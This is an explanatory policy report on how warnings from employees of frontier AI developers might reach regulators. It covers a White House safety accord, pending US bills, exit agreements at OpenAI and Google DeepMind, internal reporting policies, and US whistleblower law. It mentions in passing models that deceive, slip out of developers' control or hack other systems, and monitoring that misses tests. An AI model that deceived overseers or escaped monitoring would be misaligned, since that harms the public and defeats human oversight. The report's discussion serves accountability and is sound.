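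On 29 September, the day The New York Times reported on the ignored e-mails, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised to:

- adopt internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment
- give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems
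- hire independent auditors
- have an independent committee at board level review progress

The government announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also argued, reasonably, that frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to examine them, but the companies had just promised to hire outsiders to do so.

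On 3 December, the government and the companies agreed on deadlines. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Semafor, lists them. The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire auditors, and until the end of January 2027 to set up the committees and write standards for their internal controls. Nobody had yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls should monitor, so a company could reasonably count its largest training runs but exclude brief tests of unfinished models.

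Two weeks before the signing, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had told Senate leaders that such promises weren't enough. In a letter co-signed by other organisations, it argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and that audits must be mandatory and independent. The campaigners also wanted the government to set binding safety standards, since a company can be open about a danger and still do nothing about it.

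The best argument for the accord is speed, since its auditors are due to start about three months after the signing, whereas Congress had argued about AI for years without passing a comprehensive law. A broken promise might also have legal consequences. If a company falsely told the public that its auditors had full access, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat this as deception, and California's Attorney General could treat it as a misleading statement under SB 53. These risks don't apply to a company that does the minimum without making public claims about it.

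### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had proposed three serious AI bills by early December 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and has since revised it without his formal support. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), resembles SB 53 in many places but defines a critical safety incident much more broadly. The definition covers any loss of control and any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, whether or not anybody is hurt. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary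 on the bill.

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | 5 days | 72 hours |
| A developer loses control of a model and nobody is hurt | No report, unless the model's deception materially increases catastrophic risk | 5 days if there is a serious cybersecurity breach | 72 hours |
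| A loss of control kills someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 10 days | 72 hours |
| An employee warns that a monitor skips some tests | No report | No report | No report |

The July text would also have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following their own frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have had a financial interest in the other, apart from the auditor's pay. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, would also have needed an assessment by a government-licensed verification organisation.

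If a model that such an organisation had verified turned out not to be safe enough, the organisation would lose its licence unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. The verifier would therefore have a strong reason to put its warnings in writing, which company lawyers often advise staff not to do.

In return, companies would have gained a single national rule. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, explains that the July bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The revised bill drops that provision, so a company might have to report the same event to the federal government, California and New York under three different definitions. That would be a nuisance, but a small one for companies of this size.

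Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's existing practice into law. The public can't judge that practice very well. Forlini (2026) reported in August in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House would show its framework for vetting models only to a select group of companies.

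The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would give the government the most oversight of a company's internal work. Government evaluators would work inside the company and test models before internal use as well as before release. The government could require a company to keep a specified level of human oversight, or limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow. Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, when an employee's warning about today's models would be mostly out of date.

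The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the bills' chances. But Trump has opposed federal legislation on AI, and the bills would still need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

### Subpoenas, lawsuits and share sales

Developers can also be forced to hand over internal communications without any law about AI. A committee of Congress, for example, can issue a subpoena, an order to hand over documents or testify. Individual members can only ask, so Anthropic was free to give Representative Casar what his office considered an incomplete answer about earlier warnings, though a committee could have demanded the messages. Hashim and colleagues expected many more hearings and subpoenas after January, and thought that Nvidia's directors were likely to be subpoenaed in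 an inquiry into whether its chips had been diverted to China.

The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about the effects of chatbots on children. It could send similar orders about the monitoring of frontier models, although Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

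In a lawsuit, each side can use discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to demand relevant documents from the other. Discovery in Musk's suit revealed a good deal about OpenAI. Duball reports that OpenAI now faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in, under a California law against unauthorised access to computers. The plaintiffs will presumably want any message showing that the company had known its monitoring was weak.

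Another case might lead companies to disclose warnings in their own defence. Four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that their coordinated slowdown in AI development broke antitrust law. A natural defence is that the companies slowed down in response to real danger. E-mails from frightened staff would be good evidence of this, even if the company would not have wanted to show them to anyone a year earlier.

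A company that sells shares to the public has a separate duty to tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Anthropic's prospectus, as Duball describes it, warns that mistakes or misalignment in autonomous models could have real-world consequences and that the company could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Almost any AI developer could truthfully give the same warnings.

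But a general warning can become misleading if what it describes has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. Its legal and policy staff warned executives in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Google did not disclose the flaw, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal then revealed the flaw and the memo, and shareholders sued. A federal appeals court let the main claims go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle.

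That is 350 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, so a developer's lawyers may soon worry more about shareholder claims than about California's penalties. But securities law protects investors. It doesn't require a company that sells shares to publish its memos, and a failing safeguard might endanger the public without affecting the share price much.

### Would the OpenAI e-mails have reached a regulator?

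SB 53 was probably in force when the two OpenAI employees sent their e-mails, but it did not require the company to report them, because a complaint about monitoring isn't a critical safety incident. If OpenAI had treated the complaint as part of a risk assessment, the Office of Emergency Services might have received a sentence about incomplete monitoring, but not the employees' request or the executives' reply.

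The e-mails could still have been evidence that OpenAI was breaking SB 53, for example if its published framework promised monitoring that it wasn't doing. The Attorney General could then have sued and demanded the e-mails. But he would first have had to learn of the problem, most likely from one of the employees. The law protects some staff who make such reports.

New York's law would have added only a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. In Europe, the AI Office could have asked OpenAI how it monitored its tests, and a false answer would have exposed the company to a large fine. An honest answer would have revealed the gap, but not that anyone had complained. The White House accord came too late to cover these e-mails. Under it, a good auditor might find a similar gap, but would report it to a company committee and not to a regulator.

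Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would have had the best chance of learning about the problem in time. They would already have been on site when OpenAI tested its models, so an employee whom executives had rebuffed could have told them in person. They might never have seen the e-mails, since their main job would be to test models.

Only a subpoena or a lawsuit would reliably have produced the exact words of the e-mails, and nobody had grounds to ask for them until after the attack. The plaintiffs in San Francisco can ask now because they have read about the e-mails in the newspaper. OpenAI can then ask the judge for a protective order, which would let the lawyers read the e-mails but keep them from the public.

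## What do employment contracts and company reporting channels allow?

AI researchers usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join a company, and it normally continues after they leave. An employee has to consider this agreement before she tells a regulator, an evaluator or a newspaper about a warning. It would cover the researcher's memo about unmonitored tests, even if publishing the memo would do no harm, because the memo is company information.

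### How a contract keeps people quiet

An employee who has also signed a non-disparagement agreement can't write in a newspaper, even after resigning, that she doesn't trust her former managers to stop a dangerous test. Companies often ask for this term in return for severance pay. They have a respectable reason, since a company that a former insider accuses of recklessness may be unable to defend itself without revealing confidential information.

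Equity makes these terms much more powerful. Frontier developers pay staff partly in shares or similar rights that "vest", meaning employees earn them gradually over several years. Employees normally keep vested equity when they leave. If the company can cancel it because a departing employee refuses to sign an exit agreement, she could lose more than she earned in salary.

A company can also let her keep her shares but stop her from selling them. Staff of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, called a tender offer. If the company excludes her from these sales, she may own a million dollars of equity that she can't turn into cash.

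Many contracts also send disputes to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Arbitration is often quicker and cheaper, but much less public. In 2025 Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting *Careless People*, her memoir criticizing the company. According to Transformer, when she appeared on stage in London that November with the writer Cory Doctorow, she gestured to him to answer whenever the conversation approached Facebook. Her publisher, which had signed no contract with Meta, kept selling the book.

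### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. According to The Information, they had to sign to keep their vested equity. The paperwork also required them to keep the agreement itself secret, so a former employee who had signed couldn't explain why she wouldn't comment. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former staff who made no complaints were content or had signed the agreement.

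Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, which he said was about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Refusing preserved only his right to criticise OpenAI, because he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted as an employee.

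Few people would make that choice. A warning might slightly benefit millions of strangers, while the person who gives it bears the whole loss. Even employees who think their criticism is important may each reasonably hope that a colleague with less to lose will speak instead.

OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, removed the non-disparagement term from its standard exit papers, and apologised. Sam Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the threat to equity, although his signature was on documents that gave the company broad power over that equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely.

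OpenAI also released former employees from the non-disparagement terms they had signed, unless the company had promised not to criticise them in return. People who negotiated their own exits may therefore still be barred from criticising OpenAI. The company hasn't said how many people are still bound.

OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity also didn't guarantee that critics could sell it. That summer, US senators asked the company to give up any other power to penalise employees who spoke publicly, such as excluding them from tender offers. OpenAI replied only that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so. CNBC had reported in June that OpenAI would treat current and former staff alike in share sales, but the company didn't promise the senators that it would never exclude critics.

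In July 2024, insiders raised a third problem, complaining that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to prevent such reports. Its current policy on raising concerns explicitly allows employees to go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

### The dispute at Google DeepMind

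Two years later, some of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain found that they too had promised never to criticise their employer. They checked their contracts after a colleague, the research engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned in October 2026 over Google's growing military work. She told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life and that she had decided to ignore the ban, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

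The Washington Post obtained one of the contracts and reported on the dispute on 3 November. The contract set no end date for the ban, according to *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Dozens of employees discussed the terms on an internal messaging platform, and some posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. Nobody has disclosed how many people have such contracts.

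Two current employees told the Post anonymously that the terms make it harder to tell the public about the possible consequences of AI. One said that "often this is the only way that people find out" about harms (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

Google says it doesn't enforce the ban against former employees and has recently removed it from contracts for new staff. It also says it encourages open discussion of safety and has internal channels for concerns. But International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) notes that existing contracts remain unchanged, and the protesting staff want Google to change those too.

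Even if Google never enforces the term, employees may have reason to fight it, because it can intimidate them whether or not Google intends it to. One employee says in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* that an unenforceable term exists "to basically intimidate people".

Suppose a former engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that Google will sue her over an unpaid interview, and that defending herself would cost £150,000. Her expected cost is £3,000. But if she has £100,000 in savings, a lawsuit would use up all of it even if she eventually won, so she will focus on that risk rather than the average. She may also worry that a new employer will read the contract term and see her as a legal risk.

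Google's assurance reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because a future manager might treat an unusually damaging interview as an exception. A court might hold Google to its public statements, but the engineer would have to go to court to find out. British law also protects some disclosures whatever a contract says, but she may not know whether hers qualifies.

Google could settle most of this by sending each employee a signed release from the term, much as OpenAI wrote to its former staff in 2024. If Google does not intend to enforce the term, the release would require little more than paperwork.

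Spider's Web fairly objects, in Google's defence, that criticising her employer doesn't make an employee impartial, and that she may misjudge a risk or lack part of the context. That is a good reason for journalists to check what she tells them, but it does little to justify a lifelong ban, which stops accurate critics as well as mistaken ones. A separate confidentiality agreement already protects Google's secrets.

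### A right to warn

In June 2024, shortly after the row over OpenAI's exit agreements, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name.

They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments can't, and that ordinary whistleblower protection is too narrow because it concentrates on illegal conduct. Many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

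1. A company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with vested equity or other benefits they have already earned.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let them raise such concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
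4. It won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

A company could accept the first three without giving up control of its documents. The fourth would sometimes let the researcher give her memo to a newspaper. Under it, she should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and if the company has an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously, she should use that first. If it has none, she may go directly to the public.

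The letter doesn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, so presumably the employee does. Companies have reason to worry about this, partly because the risk of a mistaken disclosure grows with the number of people who can make one. Suppose 1,000 people can read a sensitive document, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that she must publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reaches that conclusion is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The most alarmed person effectively decides for the whole company, and a published document can't be made secret again.

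Letting the company decide would be worse, because managers who had ignored a warning would also rule on whether they had ignored it, and the principle would not protect employees when they needed it. It would be better to let the employee act first and have someone independent judge her afterwards.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains in an appendix that European law may protect someone who discloses a problem publicly if she first reported it and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit. The law may also protect her if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. A deadline is easy to check, and a court can later decide whether her belief was reasonable. An employee who publishes too hastily loses her protection, which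 should deter some employees from acting on a bad guess.

It is hard to judge whether a reporting process has failed when managers consider a warning and reject it. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring were told that the tests had to stay on schedule. Their process worked if all it had to do was give them a reply. But if a process fails whenever the employee still disagrees, employees would be justified in publishing any warning that managers failed to talk them out of.

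It seems more sensible to check whether the managers addressed the warning in their answer. An executive who explains why the existing monitor would catch the danger has done so, even if he is wrong, but one who mentions only the launch date has not. Some cases would still be close, but a reviewer could apply this test by reading two e-mails.

### Reporting a concern inside OpenAI

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. The version of 12 January 2026 is 13 pages long, up from three. It covers employees, interns, contractors and others who work for the company, but it covers former employees only in the European appendix. The open letter's signatories wanted former employees included everywhere.

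The policy separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns", and the researcher's report could take quite different routes depending on how it is classified. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally breaking the company's safety policies. Safety concerns include weak monitoring, gaps in testing and failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework.

If an employee reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two working days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team, which collects documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule. The employee should get an update within 30 days. The company may tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious enough.

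OpenAI encourages employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings and messages first, because judging them takes a lot of context. If that doesn't work, or an employee is uncomfortable doing it, they can go to the compliance team directly or through the company's Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI says it can't use the line's technical data to identify anonymous reporters, and staff can send them questions without learning who they are. Managers may still guess who made a report if few people knew about the problem.

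The compliance team then consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is "not considered a formal investigation". The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the procedure for misconduct, but an anonymous reporter will hear when the review has finished.

This procedure could work well if a middle manager has withheld the memo from superiors, because compliance staff can take it to someone more senior. It is much less useful if senior people have read the memo and decided to proceed, because the compliance team might find that the right executives made the decision knowing the facts, and close the case. That could easily have happened to the two employees who e-mailed top executives.

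A researcher will also find it hard to tell which of the two kinds of report she is making. If the company skipped the monitoring by accident, she has a safety concern. If someone skipped it deliberately, in violation of company policy, it is misconduct and she can expect an investigation. She probably won't know which it was until somebody investigates.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board hears of a safety concern only if the compliance team decides to escalate it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a German non-profit that supports employees of AI companies, points out in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the policy describes no way to appeal or to approach the committee directly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report such concerns to their officers and directors every quarter, and to send monthly updates to the employee who raised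 the concern. OpenAI may do both, but its January policy didn't promise either.

The policy lets her report to any outside authority she chooses, including regulators, the police and Congress. It doesn't mention evaluators such as METR, and it classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. She could therefore take her memo to a senator's office, but she might lose her job for showing it to evaluators OpenAI had invited in to look for such problems. NPR reports that the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October is partly about such contacts.

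### Whether a promise of no retaliation is worth much

OpenAI forbids retaliation, which it defines broadly enough to include isolating employees or taking away their responsibilities. AIWI doubts that employees could enforce this promise in court beyond the protections they already have by law. Most American technology workers have contracts that let either side end the job at any time, and these contracts usually preserve management's discretion.

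It is also hard to show why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can most of her former colleagues, who have to decide whether to report their own concerns.

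AIWI therefore advises employees to see an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious, even internally. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards to people who expose financial wrongdoing. Three-quarters of the people the SEC rewarded had reported internally first, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases it documented.

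The two figures describe different populations, since only a small and successful minority of whistleblowers get a reward. If the populations were the same, people who started inside their company would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC, but the true ratio could be quite different. One reason for the gap is that a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

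An internal report is still usually the fastest way to fix a problem. The compliance team could get the researcher's monitor extended within days, while a regulator might take months to understand what the monitor does.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, without a scandal like the one that preceded OpenAI's. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. Other internal policies, which Anthropic had not published then, cover ordinary lawbreaking and other misconduct.

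Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Before the policy came out, an employee wrote that the reporting link worked from any device, even after someone had left Anthropic. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. Reports about him go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, another co-founder and the sister of the chief executive. Both are well placed to get a problem fixed, but neither is independent of the management whose decisions an employee might want to challenge.

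| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside company's software |
| Who receives them | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If the problem is at the top | A check for conflicts of interest in misconduct cases, but no separate route for senior leaders | Reports about the officer go to the president |
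| Checks on the system itself | None promised | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

Anthropic's policy might not cover the researcher's concern, because its anonymous channel is specifically for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't promise to monitor the tests in her memo, skipping them isn't a breach. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels she could use: a general forum for safety suggestions and, if she had seen a model put to harmful use, an emergency system. OpenAI's policy would let her report the gap anonymously even if the company had never promised to close it.

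In October 2024, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and to let anyone who had signed such a term reveal that it existed. The second promise addresses secrecy, the most insidious feature of OpenAI's old exit agreements.

AIWI found in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. In December 2025, it had also listed the French developer Mistral among the companies that had published nothing or only fragments.

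Google disputes part of this. It told the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). The code names channels for complaints and forbids retaliation. Google also described its investigation procedures and timetables to the institute, but the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public policy for DeepMind and no explanation for its absence. DeepMind staff may therefore have decent channels that outsiders cannot assess.

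### Publishing the policy, then the results

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish information about their internal reporting policies, with the support of more than 35 organisations, scholars and former employees. AIWI's *AI Companies* defines three levels of openness. At Level 0, a company says only that it has a policy, and may give a hotline number. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who can report, what they can report, what protection they get, who investigates and how long it takes. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice.

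One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, wouldn't tell Transformer which one because he was still trying to work with the company.

The case for Level 1 is strong, since a list of reporting steps contains no trade secrets. Companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro publish theirs. Publishing the policy would also help staff, who could read it without alerting a manager. AIWI interviewed current and former employees of frontier developers and found that many didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. One employee said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about it.

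But managers can ignore every report even when a company has published a good policy, so Level 2 involves publishing data on how the policy works in practice. A company might publish how many reports it received and resolved, what it changed, how many reporters alleged retaliation, how many later left, and how satisfied reporters were. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published some statistics on whistleblowing.

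A company that receives three internal reports a year may be very safe, or its staff may be too frightened to report anything. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The study doesn't prove that reporting prevents trouble, since well-run companies may both encourage more reports and get into less trouble. It is still a good reason not to treat a high number of reports as a bad sign.

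Level 2 would help outsiders tell a company that acts on most reports from one that ignores them all, even if newspapers print as many complaints about each. But it would miss most internal warnings, because staff usually send those to a colleague or manager without filing a report. The e-mails to OpenAI's executives might not have appeared in the statistics. A company might also have to combine several years' figures or publish broad ranges to avoid identifying the few people who report safety concerns.

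No frontier developer had reached Level 2 when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies in the winter of 2025–26. Anthropic was the closest. It had promised to monitor its reporting system and have it reviewed, and had informally given METR some information about how much staff used it. AIWI said Anthropic would be the first AI company to reach Level 2 if it regularly published reports on the system's use and outcomes.

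## When does the law protect an employee who reveals an internal warning?

American employers can usually dismiss people for almost any reason, but whistleblower laws forbid them from punishing someone for a protected disclosure. No single law protects every employee. Sayidali and colleagues describe a patchwork of laws that generally protect private-sector staff only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most warnings about AI safety don't fall into any of those categories.

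### What a whistleblower law has to settle

A whistleblower law protects only employees who meet its definition of who is covered. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects people who report fraud against shareholders. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), two senators who wrote that protection later complained that the Labor Department had read it so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress widened the definition in 2010.

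A law must also define what an employee can report. Some laws cover only illegal acts, while others include dangers to the public. How large and how certain the danger must be depends on the law's wording. The employee usually needs only a reasonable belief, so if she had decent evidence, she keeps her protection even if she turns out to be wrong. Without this rule, employees would have to finish investigating a concern before they could safely ask for an investigation.

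The employee also has to tell the right person. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, and the company dismissed him. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the act's ban on retaliation didn't cover him, because he had told his managers but not the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

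The law is less clear about taking documents. Most of these laws protect an employee for providing information and don't mention copying files, so judges tend to look at how she got the files, how many she took and who saw them. The researcher who wrote a two-page memo about unmonitored tests would find it much easier to defend handing over the memo than handing over all of her team's code.

To protect an employee, the law needs a remedy, such as getting her job back or compensation for lost pay, and a rule about who must prove what. Employers rarely write down that they are punishing a whistleblower, so many laws require her to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

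### Dangers that no law forbids

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes an imaginary company whose new model can, with a little manipulation, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and misrepresents its test results in public. An employee reports this to a government agency in confidence. A creative prosecutor might find a crime in the company's conduct after a disaster, but when the employee is deciding whether to report it, nobody can tell her whether the company has broken the law. If a law protects only reports of illegal acts, she can't know whether it protects her.

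The legal uncertainty can last for years. Bullock and Arnold draw a comparison with Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts took years to decide which such services were illegal, and by then new ones had appeared that worked slightly differently.

California's SB 53 has indirectly narrowed this gap. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). If a company promises in its framework to monitor every test, skipping some of them breaks the law, and an employee who reports it is reporting an illegal act. But employees of a company that promises less monitoring have fewer violations they can safely report.

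### California's two laws

SB 53's whistleblower section, as reproduced on the legal reference site FindLaw, forbids a frontier developer to punish a covered employee, or silence her by contract, if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules on transparency and reporting or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

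SB 53 sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which excludes many serious accidents. Suppose the researcher believes that a model in one of the unmonitored tests might break into a hospital group's computers, injuring ten patients and causing $50 million in damage. That would be among the worst accidents AI has ever caused, but the harm she warned of would be far below the threshold.

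The employee may not be covered in any case. The definition on FindLaw includes only people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That presumably covers someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour, but probably not an engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices that some test runs never reach the monitor. Transformer points out that SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for what they could report.

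A covered employee can report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her managers, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct it. The list omits journalists, outside evaluators, and California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' own incident reports and risk summaries.

The section strongly protects the people it does cover. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that it would have, the company loses under SB 53, though it would win under the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that something is more likely than not. The judge can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and in deciding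 whether to do so must consider the effect on colleagues who might otherwise be afraid to speak.

Luskin (2025) praises SB 53 for giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights at work, but the commentary is headlined with the claim that the law "misses the mark" on whistleblower protection. The notices may even mislead some staff, because an engineer who reads one could easily assume that the law covers everyone who works there.

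California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job and reports to any government agency. The employee must suspect a violation of a law or regulation, so the law doesn't protect reports of a lawful danger, however large. The burden of proof is the same as in SB 53, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. In the FindLaw text, the general law doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. An employee who reports a crime and attaches a training recipe as evidence may therefore lose this protection. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception.

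### New York's broader rule

New York protects the researcher in the hospital example better than California does, through a law that doesn't mention AI. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* covers employees, former employees and individual contractors at every private company. They can report anything they reasonably believe breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger doesn't have to be illegal, and the law sets no minimum number of casualties.

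Before going to an official, an employee must normally try in good faith to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would conceal evidence or already knows about the problem and won't act. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring could have met this requirement with their e-mails. If they had worked in New York, the reply that the tests had to stay on schedule would have been good evidence that management knew and didn't intend to act.

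She may then go to a regulator, the police, a court, a state legislator or a member of Congress, but not to a newspaper. The law also protects an employee who objects to the dangerous practice or refuses to take part in it, so a test engineer could decline to start an unmonitored run.

The law's penalties are modest. A court can order the company to rehire the employee, pay her lost wages and legal costs, and pay a civil penalty of at most $10,000. If the violation was wilful or malicious, the court can add punitive damages, which could be much larger. It can also make her pay the company's legal costs if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

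New York nearly had a special rule for AI as well. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's Attorney General. The March 2026 amendments removed the whole section. Because the general law remains, the deletion probably did less harm than it would have in California. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, though, and researchers who work there can't choose to be covered by New York's law.

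### Investors and trade secrets

If a company has told its shareholders that it monitors all its tests, an employee's warning that it doesn't may also be a report of fraud. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that Sarbanes-Oxley may protect employees of listed companies who make such reports. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed, and Anthropic has applied to be. The protection depends on what the company told investors, so it may not cover a warning about a safeguard the company never mentioned to them.

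Under SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, nobody may take any action to impede a person from telling the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC used the rule against KBR, an engineering company that made witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could be disciplined for discussing their interviews without the legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the warning had stopped from reporting to it.

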